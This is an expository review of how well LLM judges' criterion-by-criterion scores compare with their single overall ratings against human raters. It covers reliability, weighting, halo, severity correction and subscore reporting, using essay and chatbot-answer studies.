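The crowdworkers may have based all four criterion scores on one general impression. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that the crowdworkers' scores for the four criteria came close to scoring a single item four times, while the experts and two language-model judges distinguished between the criteria. Adding crowdworkers would make such scores more reliable but not better measures of the four criteria.

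The formula also treats all disagreement between people as error. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a rater may consider two answers equally reasonable and have to pick one. Adding raters wouldn't solve this problem when a question has two sensible readings. In a test on toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first of eight judges when people's ratings included every answer they considered reasonable, but seventh when each rater had to choose one.

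Correcting for the judge's own reliability is difficult too. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested the common shortcut of measuring how consistently a judge's verdicts on different checklist questions rank the same answers. For 180 science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts gave a coefficient of 0.5223, while error-free verdicts gave 0.5231. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing how widely the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, so it can't be used as the 0.9 in the example above. Measuring the judge's own contribution requires correct verdicts for comparison or several wordings of the prompt.

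A direct test would have separate groups of people score the same texts for overall quality and for each criterion, then add raters until every set of human scores was equally reliable. Four raters would raise the reliability of the grammar scores in the example from 0.5 to 0.8. If the judge's overall rating still agreed better with people, noisy human scores couldn't be the reason.

Noise in the human ratings can't determine which of the judge's two methods agrees better with people when both are compared with the same human overall ratings, because the noise lowers both correlations by the same proportion.

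### A formula with the wrong weights

A worked example shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Suppose essays vary in two independent qualities, ideas and grammar, each with a variance of 1. A person's overall rating is exactly 0.8 × ideas + 0.2 × grammar. The judge scores ideas and grammar separately and also gives an overall rating using the person's weights. Each of the judge's three scores has an independent random error with a variance of 0.5.

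The person's ratings have a variance of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The correlations with them are:

- **Equal sum of the judge's two scores:** the covariance is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and the variance of the sum is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, so the correlation is 1 / √(3 × 0.68) = 0.70.
- **Judge's overall rating:** √(0.68 / (0.68 + 0.5)) = 0.76.
- **Sum weighted 0.8 and 0.2:** the two errors now add only 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34, so the correlation is √(0.68 / (0.68 + 0.34)) = 0.82.

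If people weight the two qualities equally, the equal sum has the right weights and correlates at 0.82, while the overall rating correlates at 0.71. With the same judge and the same amount of error, which score matches people better depends on how they weight the two qualities.

It also depends on the assumptions. The next table returns to people who weight the qualities 0.8 and 0.2, and changes one assumption at a time:

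| Change | Equal sum | Judge's overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Ideas and grammar correlate at 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| The judge makes the same error on ideas as on grammar | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| The judge weights ideas and grammar equally in its overall rating | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Giving grammar too much weight matters less when good ideas and good grammar tend to go together. In this example, the equal sum does better than the overall rating once the two qualities correlate at more than about 0.3. Wrong weights are therefore a weaker explanation for essays, whose traits are usually related, than for chatbot answers, where meeting one requirement does little to predict meeting the next. The example also assumes that the overall rating has the same error variance as each criterion score, although it varies less, and this favors the sum. If the overall rating's error variance were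 0.34 instead of 0.5, it would do as well as the correctly weighted sum.

The last row of the table may describe a real case. On essay prompt 1, GPT-4o's overall ratings had a tau of only 0.437 with the human overall scores but 0.574 with the combined human trait scores. For Llama on this prompt, and for both judges on the other two, the two figures were within 0.03. The trait scores include conventions, which the overall raters had to ignore. GPT-4o was told to ignore them too, but it may have counted them anyway. That would help explain why its overall ratings did so badly on this prompt, and it would show that asking for one rating doesn't guarantee that the judge will weight the criteria as people do.

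The best evidence that wrong weights are the cause comes from chatbot answers, where people usually preferred the answer that scored higher once the basic requirements counted for more. But changing the weights of a sum often makes little difference, as Qian and colleagues found. Gunjal and colleagues also report that removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional did not hurt the trained model, which scored 38.8% on HealthBench without the labels and 37.2% with them. A judge may give a safe dose more weight than a neatly presented calculation even without labels.

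A study can isolate the effect of the weights by keeping the judge's criterion scores fixed, fitting the weights to human overall ratings on half the texts, and comparing the equally weighted and fitted sums on the other half. If the fitted sum agrees with human ratings as well as the judge's overall rating does, the weights were the problem. If it still does worse, no simple weighting of those scores is likely to be enough, perhaps because a criterion is missing or because one requirement is so important that nothing else can make up for failing it. Cao and colleagues ran a test close to this one, and their fitted weights did better than the judges' own verdicts, though the verdicts weren't fitted to the same labels.

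### Qualities missing from the list

As Sadler argues, an overall judgment can take in qualities that a fixed list leaves out.

If people value three independent qualities equally and the list covers only two, a judge that scores both without error will still produce a sum that correlates with people's overall ratings at only √(2/3), or 0.82. Even so, the sum can match people better than the judge's single overall rating does. With the error variance of 0.5 from the earlier example, the two-criterion sum would correlate at 0.67 and the judge's overall rating at 0.63, because the sum averages two errors.

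People seem to care about things a request doesn't spell out. Chen and colleagues use a separate type of rubric for criteria that users expect but never state. Furuhashi and colleagues read 89 checklist questions that had helped a judge agree with people, and found that about 30% covered important points the request hadn't mentioned.

Training experiments support the same conclusion. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with one general list of criteria, such as "response is concise", produced a worse model than training with lists written for each question. Keeping only the essential criteria also lowered the HealthBench score, from 37.2% to 34.9%. This suggests that including the less important criteria helped, though labeling them as less important had no added benefit.

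A list can also contain too much. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) reports both problems in its claim-checking experiment on ASQA. Lists taken from the answer missed omissions, while lists taken from the reference counted omissions that a reader might excuse. Zhang concludes that what to split should depend on what the label measures.

Cao and colleagues gained little by expanding their list from six qualities to 87, which suggests that missing qualities weren't the main problem in their data. But all 87 were general qualities such as clarity, so the list could still have missed something specific to a request.

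To find out whether a list of criteria is incomplete, researchers could first predict people's overall ratings from human criterion scores, so that the judge's scoring errors don't affect the prediction. They could then check whether the judge's overall rating predicts the variation that the criterion scores leave unexplained. If it does, the judge is probably responding to something that people value and the list lacks. Each criterion would need several raters, because noise in their scores can also leave variation that the judge's rating predicts. Asking raters to explain the overall ratings that were furthest from the predictions might reveal the missing criterion, which researchers could test by adding it to the list.

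### Criteria that interfere with one another

A judge that scores everything in one call might do worse because it has more instructions to follow, or because each score influences the next. The strongest evidence is that agreement with human raters on chatbot answers fell sharply when the judges answered all the yes-or-no questions together. Llama 70B's agreement on cohesion also fell when its prompt described all six traits at length.

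However, on the chatbot answers, the overall rating also matched human raters better than criterion scores from separate calls did. Interference can't explain that result, because the judge scores only one criterion per call. For essays, even scoring all the criteria in one call lowered agreement with human raters only slightly.

The number of items in the call doesn't seem to fully explain why splitting an answer into claims can do worse than a whole-answer verdict. If long lists overloaded the judge, the gap should have grown on questions with more parts. Zhang found no steady increase on ASQA, whose questions had from two to more than five parts. On QAMPARI, the gap was larger for GPT-4.1 and Gemini when the reference listed eight or more answers, reaching 12.3 percentage points. But those judges also had to copy out longer lists, so the extra writing could be the cause.

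Separating these possibilities takes four prompts with identical wording for the grammar criterion:

| Prompt | Criteria described | Scores requested |
|---|---|---|
| A | Grammar | Grammar |
| B | All five | Grammar |
| C | All five | All five, grammar first |
| D | All five | All five, grammar last |

A drop in agreement from A to B would show that reading the other criteria is enough to interfere with the judge's rating. A drop from C to D would suggest that the scores the judge had already written were interfering. Researchers would need to vary the order of the descriptions independently of the order of the scores, since a criterion's place in the prompt can affect its score. They should also repeat the test for other traits, because grammar may be unusually easy or hard to isolate.

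### Harshness on particular traits

Of the five explanations, severity has the clearest numerical support but applies to the fewest cases. It accounts for more than half of the gap between Llama 70B's kappas for overall quality and for the ELLIPSE traits. It does not explain the low agreement on content in DREsS or the results of Huynh and colleagues, who used tau.

Severity also matters less when a formula combines the scores and the aim is to rank texts, because a constant error on one trait lowers every sum by the same amount.

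This explanation is the easiest to test. Researchers can estimate the judge's average error on one sample of essays, subtract it from the judge's scores on another sample and recalculate kappa. Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting judges this way and measured how many essays it takes to detect a steady error. On ELLIPSE, five essays, the smallest number they tried, were enough for at least nine in ten combinations of model, trait and prompt. Small errors took far more essays to detect. With the full rubric, Llama 70B's average error on ASAP 2.0 was only 0.05, and detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

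However, correcting an error accurately takes more essays than detecting it. The published figures imply that Llama 70B's errors on ELLIPSE grammar have a standard deviation of about 0.63. A correction based on five essays could be wrong by more than half a point, while one based on 100 would usually be within about 0.12 points of the right value. If kappa on grammar rose to the level for overall quality after the correction, severity would fully explain the gap between them.

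### The cases side by side

The table lists the most likely reason for each result. In several cases, the reason is the study's design, such as using different essays or measuring agreement in a way that favors one format, rather than any of the five explanations.

| Case | Comparison | Same texts? | Winner | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kucia and colleagues, essays | Like with like | No | Overall rating | Harshness on some traits, and different essays and raters |
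| Huynh and colleagues, essays | Like with like | Yes | Mixed: overall on most, traits for GPT-4o on prompt 1 | Noisier human trait scores; on prompt 1, GPT-4o may have weighted the traits differently from people |
| Huynh and colleagues, essays | Common target | Yes | Usually overall rating | A strict rule for combining traits |
| Huynh and colleagues, chatbot answers | Like with like | Yes | Overall rating | A lower maximum tau for yes-or-no answers, plus interference in joint calls |
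| Huynh and colleagues, chatbot answers | Common target | Yes | Overall rating | Equal weights, plus interference in joint calls |
| Lee and colleagues, essays | Common target | Yes | Averaged traits | Written criteria and rescaled scores, which the overall rating lacked |
| Zhang, incomplete answers | Common target (constructed labels) | Yes | Whole answer over splitting the answer; splitting the reference over both | Omissions appear only on a list taken from the reference |
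| Yu and colleagues, legal answers | Both judge scores against each type of expert score | Within each type | Whichever judge score matched the experts' format | The two expert scores measure different things |
| Furuhashi and colleagues, chatbot answers | Overall verdict with or without a checklist | Yes | Checklist for most judges on pairs; no clear winner on single answers | The checklist reminds the judge of relevant points |
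| Hashemi and colleagues, conversations | Common target | Yes | Nine questions combined | Learned weights and information from the extra questions |
| Cao and colleagues, chatbot answers | Common target | Yes | Learned weights; a fine-tuned overall verdict for most judges when labels were plentiful | Weights fitted to the labels |
| Nikishina and colleagues, product comparisons | Like with like, using a sum as the total | Yes | Separate scores | Generous errors that add up, and a measure that favors separate scores |
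| Gunjal and colleagues, medical and science training | Trained models' test scores | Same training questions | One rating with the rubric in view | Probably fixed weights and yes-or-no verdicts |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical training | Trained models' test scores | Same training questions | One rating with the rubric in view | In a sum, easy criteria make up for a critical failure |

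## What each design can tell a writer about what to fix

A classmate of the student who wrote the school-hours essay might hand in this:

> School should start at nine o'clock. Nine o'clock is a better starting time than eight o'clock. Every school has a starting time, and every student has to follow it. For that reason, the starting time of a school is important. In conclusion, nine o'clock would be better.

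One essay may have strong ideas but many verb errors, while another has flawless grammar but gives no reason for its claim. A judge might rate both essays 4 overall, but score the first 5 for ideas, 4 for organization and 2 for grammar, and the second 2, 4 and 5. The first student needs to work on verbs and the second needs an argument, but neither could learn that from the overall rating alone.

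The overall rating also doesn't show how much each quality counted. Correcting the verbs could raise the first essay to a 5 if the judge gave grammar a lot of weight, but it wouldn't change the rating if the judge ignored grammar, as the human raters of the eighth-grade essays had to.

A single overall rating also doesn't show clearly whether a revision helped. Suppose the first student fixes every verb but cuts the sentence about riding the bus, which answered an objection. Grammar rises from 2 to 5, ideas fall from 5 to 3, and the overall rating may well stay at 4. With only that rating, the student can't see that one change helped and the other hurt. A change in the rating may also mean little, since judges often give a different rating when they score the same text again.

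### Comments beside a rating

A judge can also write a comment, such as "convincing argument, but check your verbs". A sentence like that might be enough for these two short essays, but longer texts with many faults are harder to cover this way.

Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, had three models assess 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. For each of nine criteria, from choice of sources to academic vocabulary, the model gave a score and a comment. The researchers asked about all nine criteria at once, about one after another in the same conversation, or about each in a separate prompt. They then used a language model to count the problems that each comment identified:

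| Problems per comment | All nine at once | One at a time, same conversation | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2 | 6.6 | 6.4 |

When the model commented on all the criteria at once, its comments were also less likely to point to a particular passage or offer a correction. Most of the improvement came from giving each criterion its own reply, even though the model could still see its earlier answers. The most likely reason is that a single reply left little room for each criterion. The way the model was asked affected its scores much less than its comments.

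The experiment didn't include comments given with an overall rating, but they may have the same weakness, since each would also have to cover every quality in one reply. Listing more problems per comment isn't always better. Eight problems on each of nine criteria come to more than seventy, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether students revised better with longer comments.

A comment may also fail to explain the score next to it. In the main experiment, the models wrote the score first, so the comment could only justify a score they had already given. Scores fell as the number of problems rose, but the rank correlations were only −0.23 to −0.56 for the models and −0.17 to −0.47 for three human assessors, so a student who fixes every problem the comment mentions can't count on a higher score.

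### Criterion scores that share one impression

Separate scores for ideas, organization and grammar would help both students, provided each score reflects its own criterion. If a general impression determines all three, the first student might get 4, 4 and 4. Those scores are no more informative than a single 4, and they wrongly suggest that the grammar is fine.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this kind of halo in an audit of 12 judges and 2,377 essays. Of the essays, 977 were practice essays for Brazil's national high-school exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria, and 1,400 came from ASAP. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data.

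To allow for the real connection between writing skills, Sunkavalli used a three-step method:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one and divide by the spread that the model expects. The result is the residual.
3. For each judge, correlate the residuals for every pair of criteria across all the essays, and average the correlations. Five criteria make ten pairs.

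The model in the first step is a many-facet Rasch model. Leaving out a term for repeated scoring, it has this form:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives level k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gives the level below. The essay's quality is θ, the judge's severity is α, the criterion's difficulty is δ, and the difficulty of reaching level k is τₖ.

Suppose the model predicts 120 points for argument and 80 for grammar, and the judge gives 160 and 120, so both residuals are +40. If the two residuals rise and fall together over hundreds of essays, something besides general quality is affecting both scores. It could be halo, but the judge might also have good reasons to like some essays more than other raters do, or the two criteria might be linked, as grammar and vocabulary probably are.

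On the Brazilian essays, the average residual correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The planned comparison was with trained human raters of two ASAP prompts, who averaged 0.15, so the judges seemed to show more halo than people. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays on one rubric, while the people had scored English essays on others. When the judges scored the ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters, the result reversed:

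| Residual correlation | Judges (median) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP prompt 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP prompt 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either prompt. The human figures had also changed, from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to the human scores alone, to 0.36 to 0.59 when the model included the judges. With only two raters, each rater's impression probably strongly influences the estimate of the essay's quality, so less of that impression is left in the residuals. Halo figures from studies with different raters or rubrics are therefore not comparable. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first, and considers the question unresolved.

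In a further test, also not pre-registered, six inexpensive judges scored 125 of the Brazilian essays with a separate call for each criterion, to see whether this would reduce halo. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges.

### Less halo without better accuracy

Less halo doesn't guarantee that each score is closer to the human one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared the accuracy of joint and separate calls on nine panels (sets of texts with human ratings), including chemistry answers, medical advice, chatbot dialogue and ELLIPSE essays. The judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave a verdict on every criterion in both conditions.

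Accuracy differed significantly in only four of the 27 comparisons (three judges times nine panels). Two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both favored joint calls, which raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy on ELLIPSE by about 6 percentage points. Luna also scored less harshly in joint calls, which may account for part of its gain. Despite this gain, its accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%.

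Huynh and colleagues found that judges did worse on yes-or-no questions when they answered them together in one call. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't find this on the two panels of such questions. Their newer judges reason before they answer, which may help them keep the questions apart, but the judges weren't tested without reasoning.

Separate calls could still give students better feedback without improving accuracy. Suppose people give the school-hours essay 5, 4 and 2, with the 2 for grammar. A joint call that returns 4, 4 and 4 matches one of the three scores. Separate calls that return 4, 3 and 2 also match one, but only the separate calls show that grammar is the weakest point. Accuracy on single verdicts doesn't measure this difference.

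A text's verdicts also depended on whether the judge was asked in separate calls or a joint one. The two setups gave different verdicts in 12% to 24% of cases, depending on the judge. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the same joint calls for a tenth of the texts, only 7% to 14% of verdicts changed. Two students with equally good grammar could therefore get different grammar scores if their teachers set up the judge differently, even though both setups are about equally accurate on average.

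Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests as joint calls but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini.

### Correcting a harsh judge

Severity can distort a profile as well. If a judge is especially harsh on grammar, as Llama 70B was on ELLIPSE, grammar will look like almost every student's weakness.

Sunkavalli's judges differed much more in severity than in how well they ranked essays. On the Brazilian essays, their correlations with the human totals were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average totals ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it.

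Severity also depended on the format. When 11 of the judges gave a single overall score instead of five criterion scores, their severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Other figures in the paper imply that a standard deviation is about 180 points, so these extremes are about −140 and +75 points. A correction that works for a judge's overall ratings may therefore be badly wrong for the sum of its criterion scores.

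To test such corrections, Sunkavalli estimated them from a small sample of human-scored essays and applied them to 400 others. The error below is the square root of the average squared gap between judge and human totals:

| Correction | Error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average error on 10 essays | 167 |
| Subtract the average error on 30 essays | 162 |
| Subtract the average error on 100 essays | 160 |
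| Fit a straight line to 100 essays | 154 |
| Match the distribution of scores on 100 essays | 178 |

Ten essays provide most of the benefit, but even the best correction leaves a large error. Giving every essay the human average would produce an error of about 180. The corrections change the level of the judge's scores, while most of the remaining error comes from disagreement about which essays are better.

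The effect on passing and failing was much larger. With a pass mark of 600, one very harsh judge failed 56% of all the essays even though they had passing human scores. Subtracting the judge's average error reduced this to 10%, but the judge then also passed 16% of all the essays when it should have failed them.

A constant correction also assumes that the judge is equally harsh on good and bad essays. The judges were harsher on stronger essays on two of the four ASAP prompts, but not on the third, and on the fourth they were harsher on weaker essays. The corrections in the table apply only to the total, so a teacher giving feedback would have to estimate a separate correction for each criterion.

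If the company updates the model while a student is revising over several months, the update can shift the student's scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a student who improved an essay between the two versions could seem to have made it worse. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false drop on average. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit.

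### Is a criterion score worth reporting?

Even an unbiased grammar score may be too noisy to use. Test developers have a rule for when to report subscores, the scores on separate parts of a test. The rule, introduced in *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008), is that a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average a student would get over many equivalent versions of that part.

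The total can be the better predictor because it uses more questions and so contains less random error, and because students who do well on one part tend to do well on the others. The share of the variation in the true subscore that each score predicts is:

- **Subscore:** its own reliability.
- **Total:** (correlation between the true subscore and the true total)² × reliability of the total.

Suppose the subscore has a reliability of 0.70 and the total has a reliability of 0.90. If their true scores correlate at 0.95, the total predicts 0.95² × 0.90, or 0.81, of the variance in the true subscore. That is more than the 0.70 the subscore itself predicts, so the subscore isn't worth reporting. If the true scores correlate at only 0.80, the total predicts 0.58 and the subscore is worth reporting. The total and the subscore predict equally well at a correlation of about 0.88.

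Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, apply the rule to a test for prospective teachers. An imaginary candidate scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a nearly average total. The subscore gives an estimate of 13.1 for her true mathematics score, and the total gives 18.3. The mathematics subscore predicts 0.85 of the variation and the total predicts 0.76, so 13.1 is the better estimate and the candidate should know about it. In science, the subscore predicts 0.72 and the total 0.79, so the total is the better guide to candidates' true science scores.

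Many tests fail this check. In a survey of 25 tests that Sinharay and colleagues describe, 16 had no subscore worth reporting. Broader scores are more likely to pass. Wedman and Lyrén (2015), in *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores*, found that the verbal and quantitative scores on a college admission test passed under every method they tried. Of the smaller subtests within those sections, nearly all passed under some methods and none under others.

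Applying the rule to a judge requires care, because a judge can be consistently wrong. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call, which only means that the judge would give much the same score again. A judge whose general impression always determined its grammar score could be just as reliable. Zhu also showed that a developer can't isolate the judge's reliability from how consistently its verdicts on different questions rank the same texts.

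A safer check uses human scores as the target. If a judge's grammar score is worth reporting, it should predict the average human grammar score better than the judge's overall rating does. Bannò and colleagues provide the figures for such a comparison. They had three models score 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, overall and on ten criteria, with a separate call for each criterion. The human reference combined the scores of 12 raters, chosen from 80 for their consistency. The table shows rank correlations with the human scores on three criteria:

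| Human score to predict | Rater's score | GPT-4.1 | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Same criterion | 0.848 | 0.753 | 0.814 | 0.737 |
| Complexity | Overall | 0.927 | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.763 |
| Logicality | Same criterion | 0.810 | 0.769 | 0.824 | 0.723 |
| Logicality | Overall | 0.921 | 0.764 | 0.771 | 0.762 |
| Willingness to communicate | Same criterion | 0.340 | 0.457 | 0.554 | 0.696 |
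| Willingness to communicate | Overall | 0.910 | 0.754 | 0.724 | 0.750 |

The criterion scores from GPT-4.1 and from a single human rater fail on all three criteria. Llama's pass on complexity and logicality. Qwen's pass on the same two, but by margins so small that they could be due to chance. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to run significance tests for Haberman's original comparison.

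The human scores partly explain the results. The raters' combined scores on these criteria correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with their combined overall scores, so a criterion score could add very little. The raters had given the overall score first, which may have pulled the other scores toward it. The students who wrote well may also have done so in every respect.

Developers need to check agreement on each criterion, because a high average can hide low agreement on one of them. In *ValueBlindBench* (2026), several judges scored explanations of investment decisions on six criteria. Their agreement with one another, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.72 across all the criteria but only 0.20 for awareness of constraints. These figures don't measure agreement with human raters.

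### Using both kinds of score

A developer can also combine a criterion score with the overall rating to get what testing researchers call an augmented subscore. Wedman and Lyrén consider this worthwhile if the combination closes at least 10% of the gap between the better single predictor and perfect prediction. If the criterion score has a predictive accuracy of 0.82 and the overall rating 0.84, the combination has to reach at least 0.856.

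With a judge, one could combine the grammar score with an overall rating from a separate call. If the errors in the two are unrelated, the best weighted combination predicts this share of the variation in true grammar scores:

(a + b − 2ab) / (1 − ab)

Here a and b are the shares that the grammar score and the overall rating each predict alone. With the reliabilities from the earlier example, a is 0.70. The two scores together predict 0.87 if b is 0.81, and 0.79 if b is 0.58. A grammar score that isn't worth reporting by itself can therefore still improve the estimate. Halo would make the gain smaller, because the two scores would share some of their errors.

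Combining the scores also makes weaknesses look smaller. Suppose a student's observed grammar score is 1.5 standard deviations below average and the overall rating is average. With a true correlation of 0.80, the combined estimate of the student's grammar is 0.9 standard deviations below average, while the estimate from the grammar score alone is 1.3 below. The combined estimate is more accurate on average, but it may understate the problem for a student with an unusual profile.

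Bannò and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove the student's general level to show what stands out. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each criterion score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average essay on that criterion.
2. Average the converted scores for each student.
3. Compare each criterion with the student's own average. A criterion is a weakness if it falls below that average by at least one standard deviation of such gaps across all the essays. It is a strength if it is at least that far above.

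Suppose the school-hours essay gets +0.9 for ideas, 0.0 for organization and −1.5 for grammar. The average is −0.2, so ideas are 1.1 above it, organization 0.2 above it and grammar 1.3 below it. If the gaps for each criterion have a standard deviation of 0.8, ideas count as a strength and grammar as a weakness.

The first step removes any constant harshness, so a judge that takes a point off everyone's grammar no longer makes grammar look like everyone's weakness. The third step removes most of the effect of a general impression that raises or lowers all of a student's scores. The resulting profile doesn't show how good the essay is, since an excellent writer's weakest point may be better than a poor writer's strongest. Bannò and colleagues therefore propose using profiles together with scores that compare students.

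They tested whether the judges could find the strengths and weaknesses in the human reference scores. Their measure, F0.5, combines precision and recall, as F2 did for the legal answers, but it gives precision more weight, because a false warning can mislead a student. They adjusted the results as if one in ten cases were a real strength or weakness, so flagging everything would score about 12 out of 100. The averages over the ten criteria were:

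| Rater | Weaknesses | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

These scores are low. A judge would get about 33 if a third of its warnings were correct and it found a third of the real weaknesses. Bannò and colleagues conclude that models tend to be better than one human rater at finding weaknesses, while people are better at finding strengths. The averages only partly support this, because GPT-4.1 is the only model that beats the human rater on weaknesses, and Llama slightly beats that rater on strengths. On average, two human raters together did better than any of the models.

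The results varied widely by criterion. GPT-4.1 scored 74 for finding essays with unusually strong complexity, but only 16 for weak willingness to communicate. Its overall rating had still ranked students on complexity better than its complexity score had. A criterion score can therefore be worse than an overall rating for comparing students and still help show what stands out in one student's work.

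Many of the strengths and weaknesses in this test were probably small. Because the human criterion scores correlated so closely with the overall scores, a gap large enough to count may have been only about 0.1 to 0.2 of the standard deviation between students. The method flags the largest gaps in any set of essays, even if all are tiny. A teacher who uses it would need to set a minimum gap, so that students don't spend time on differences too small to matter.
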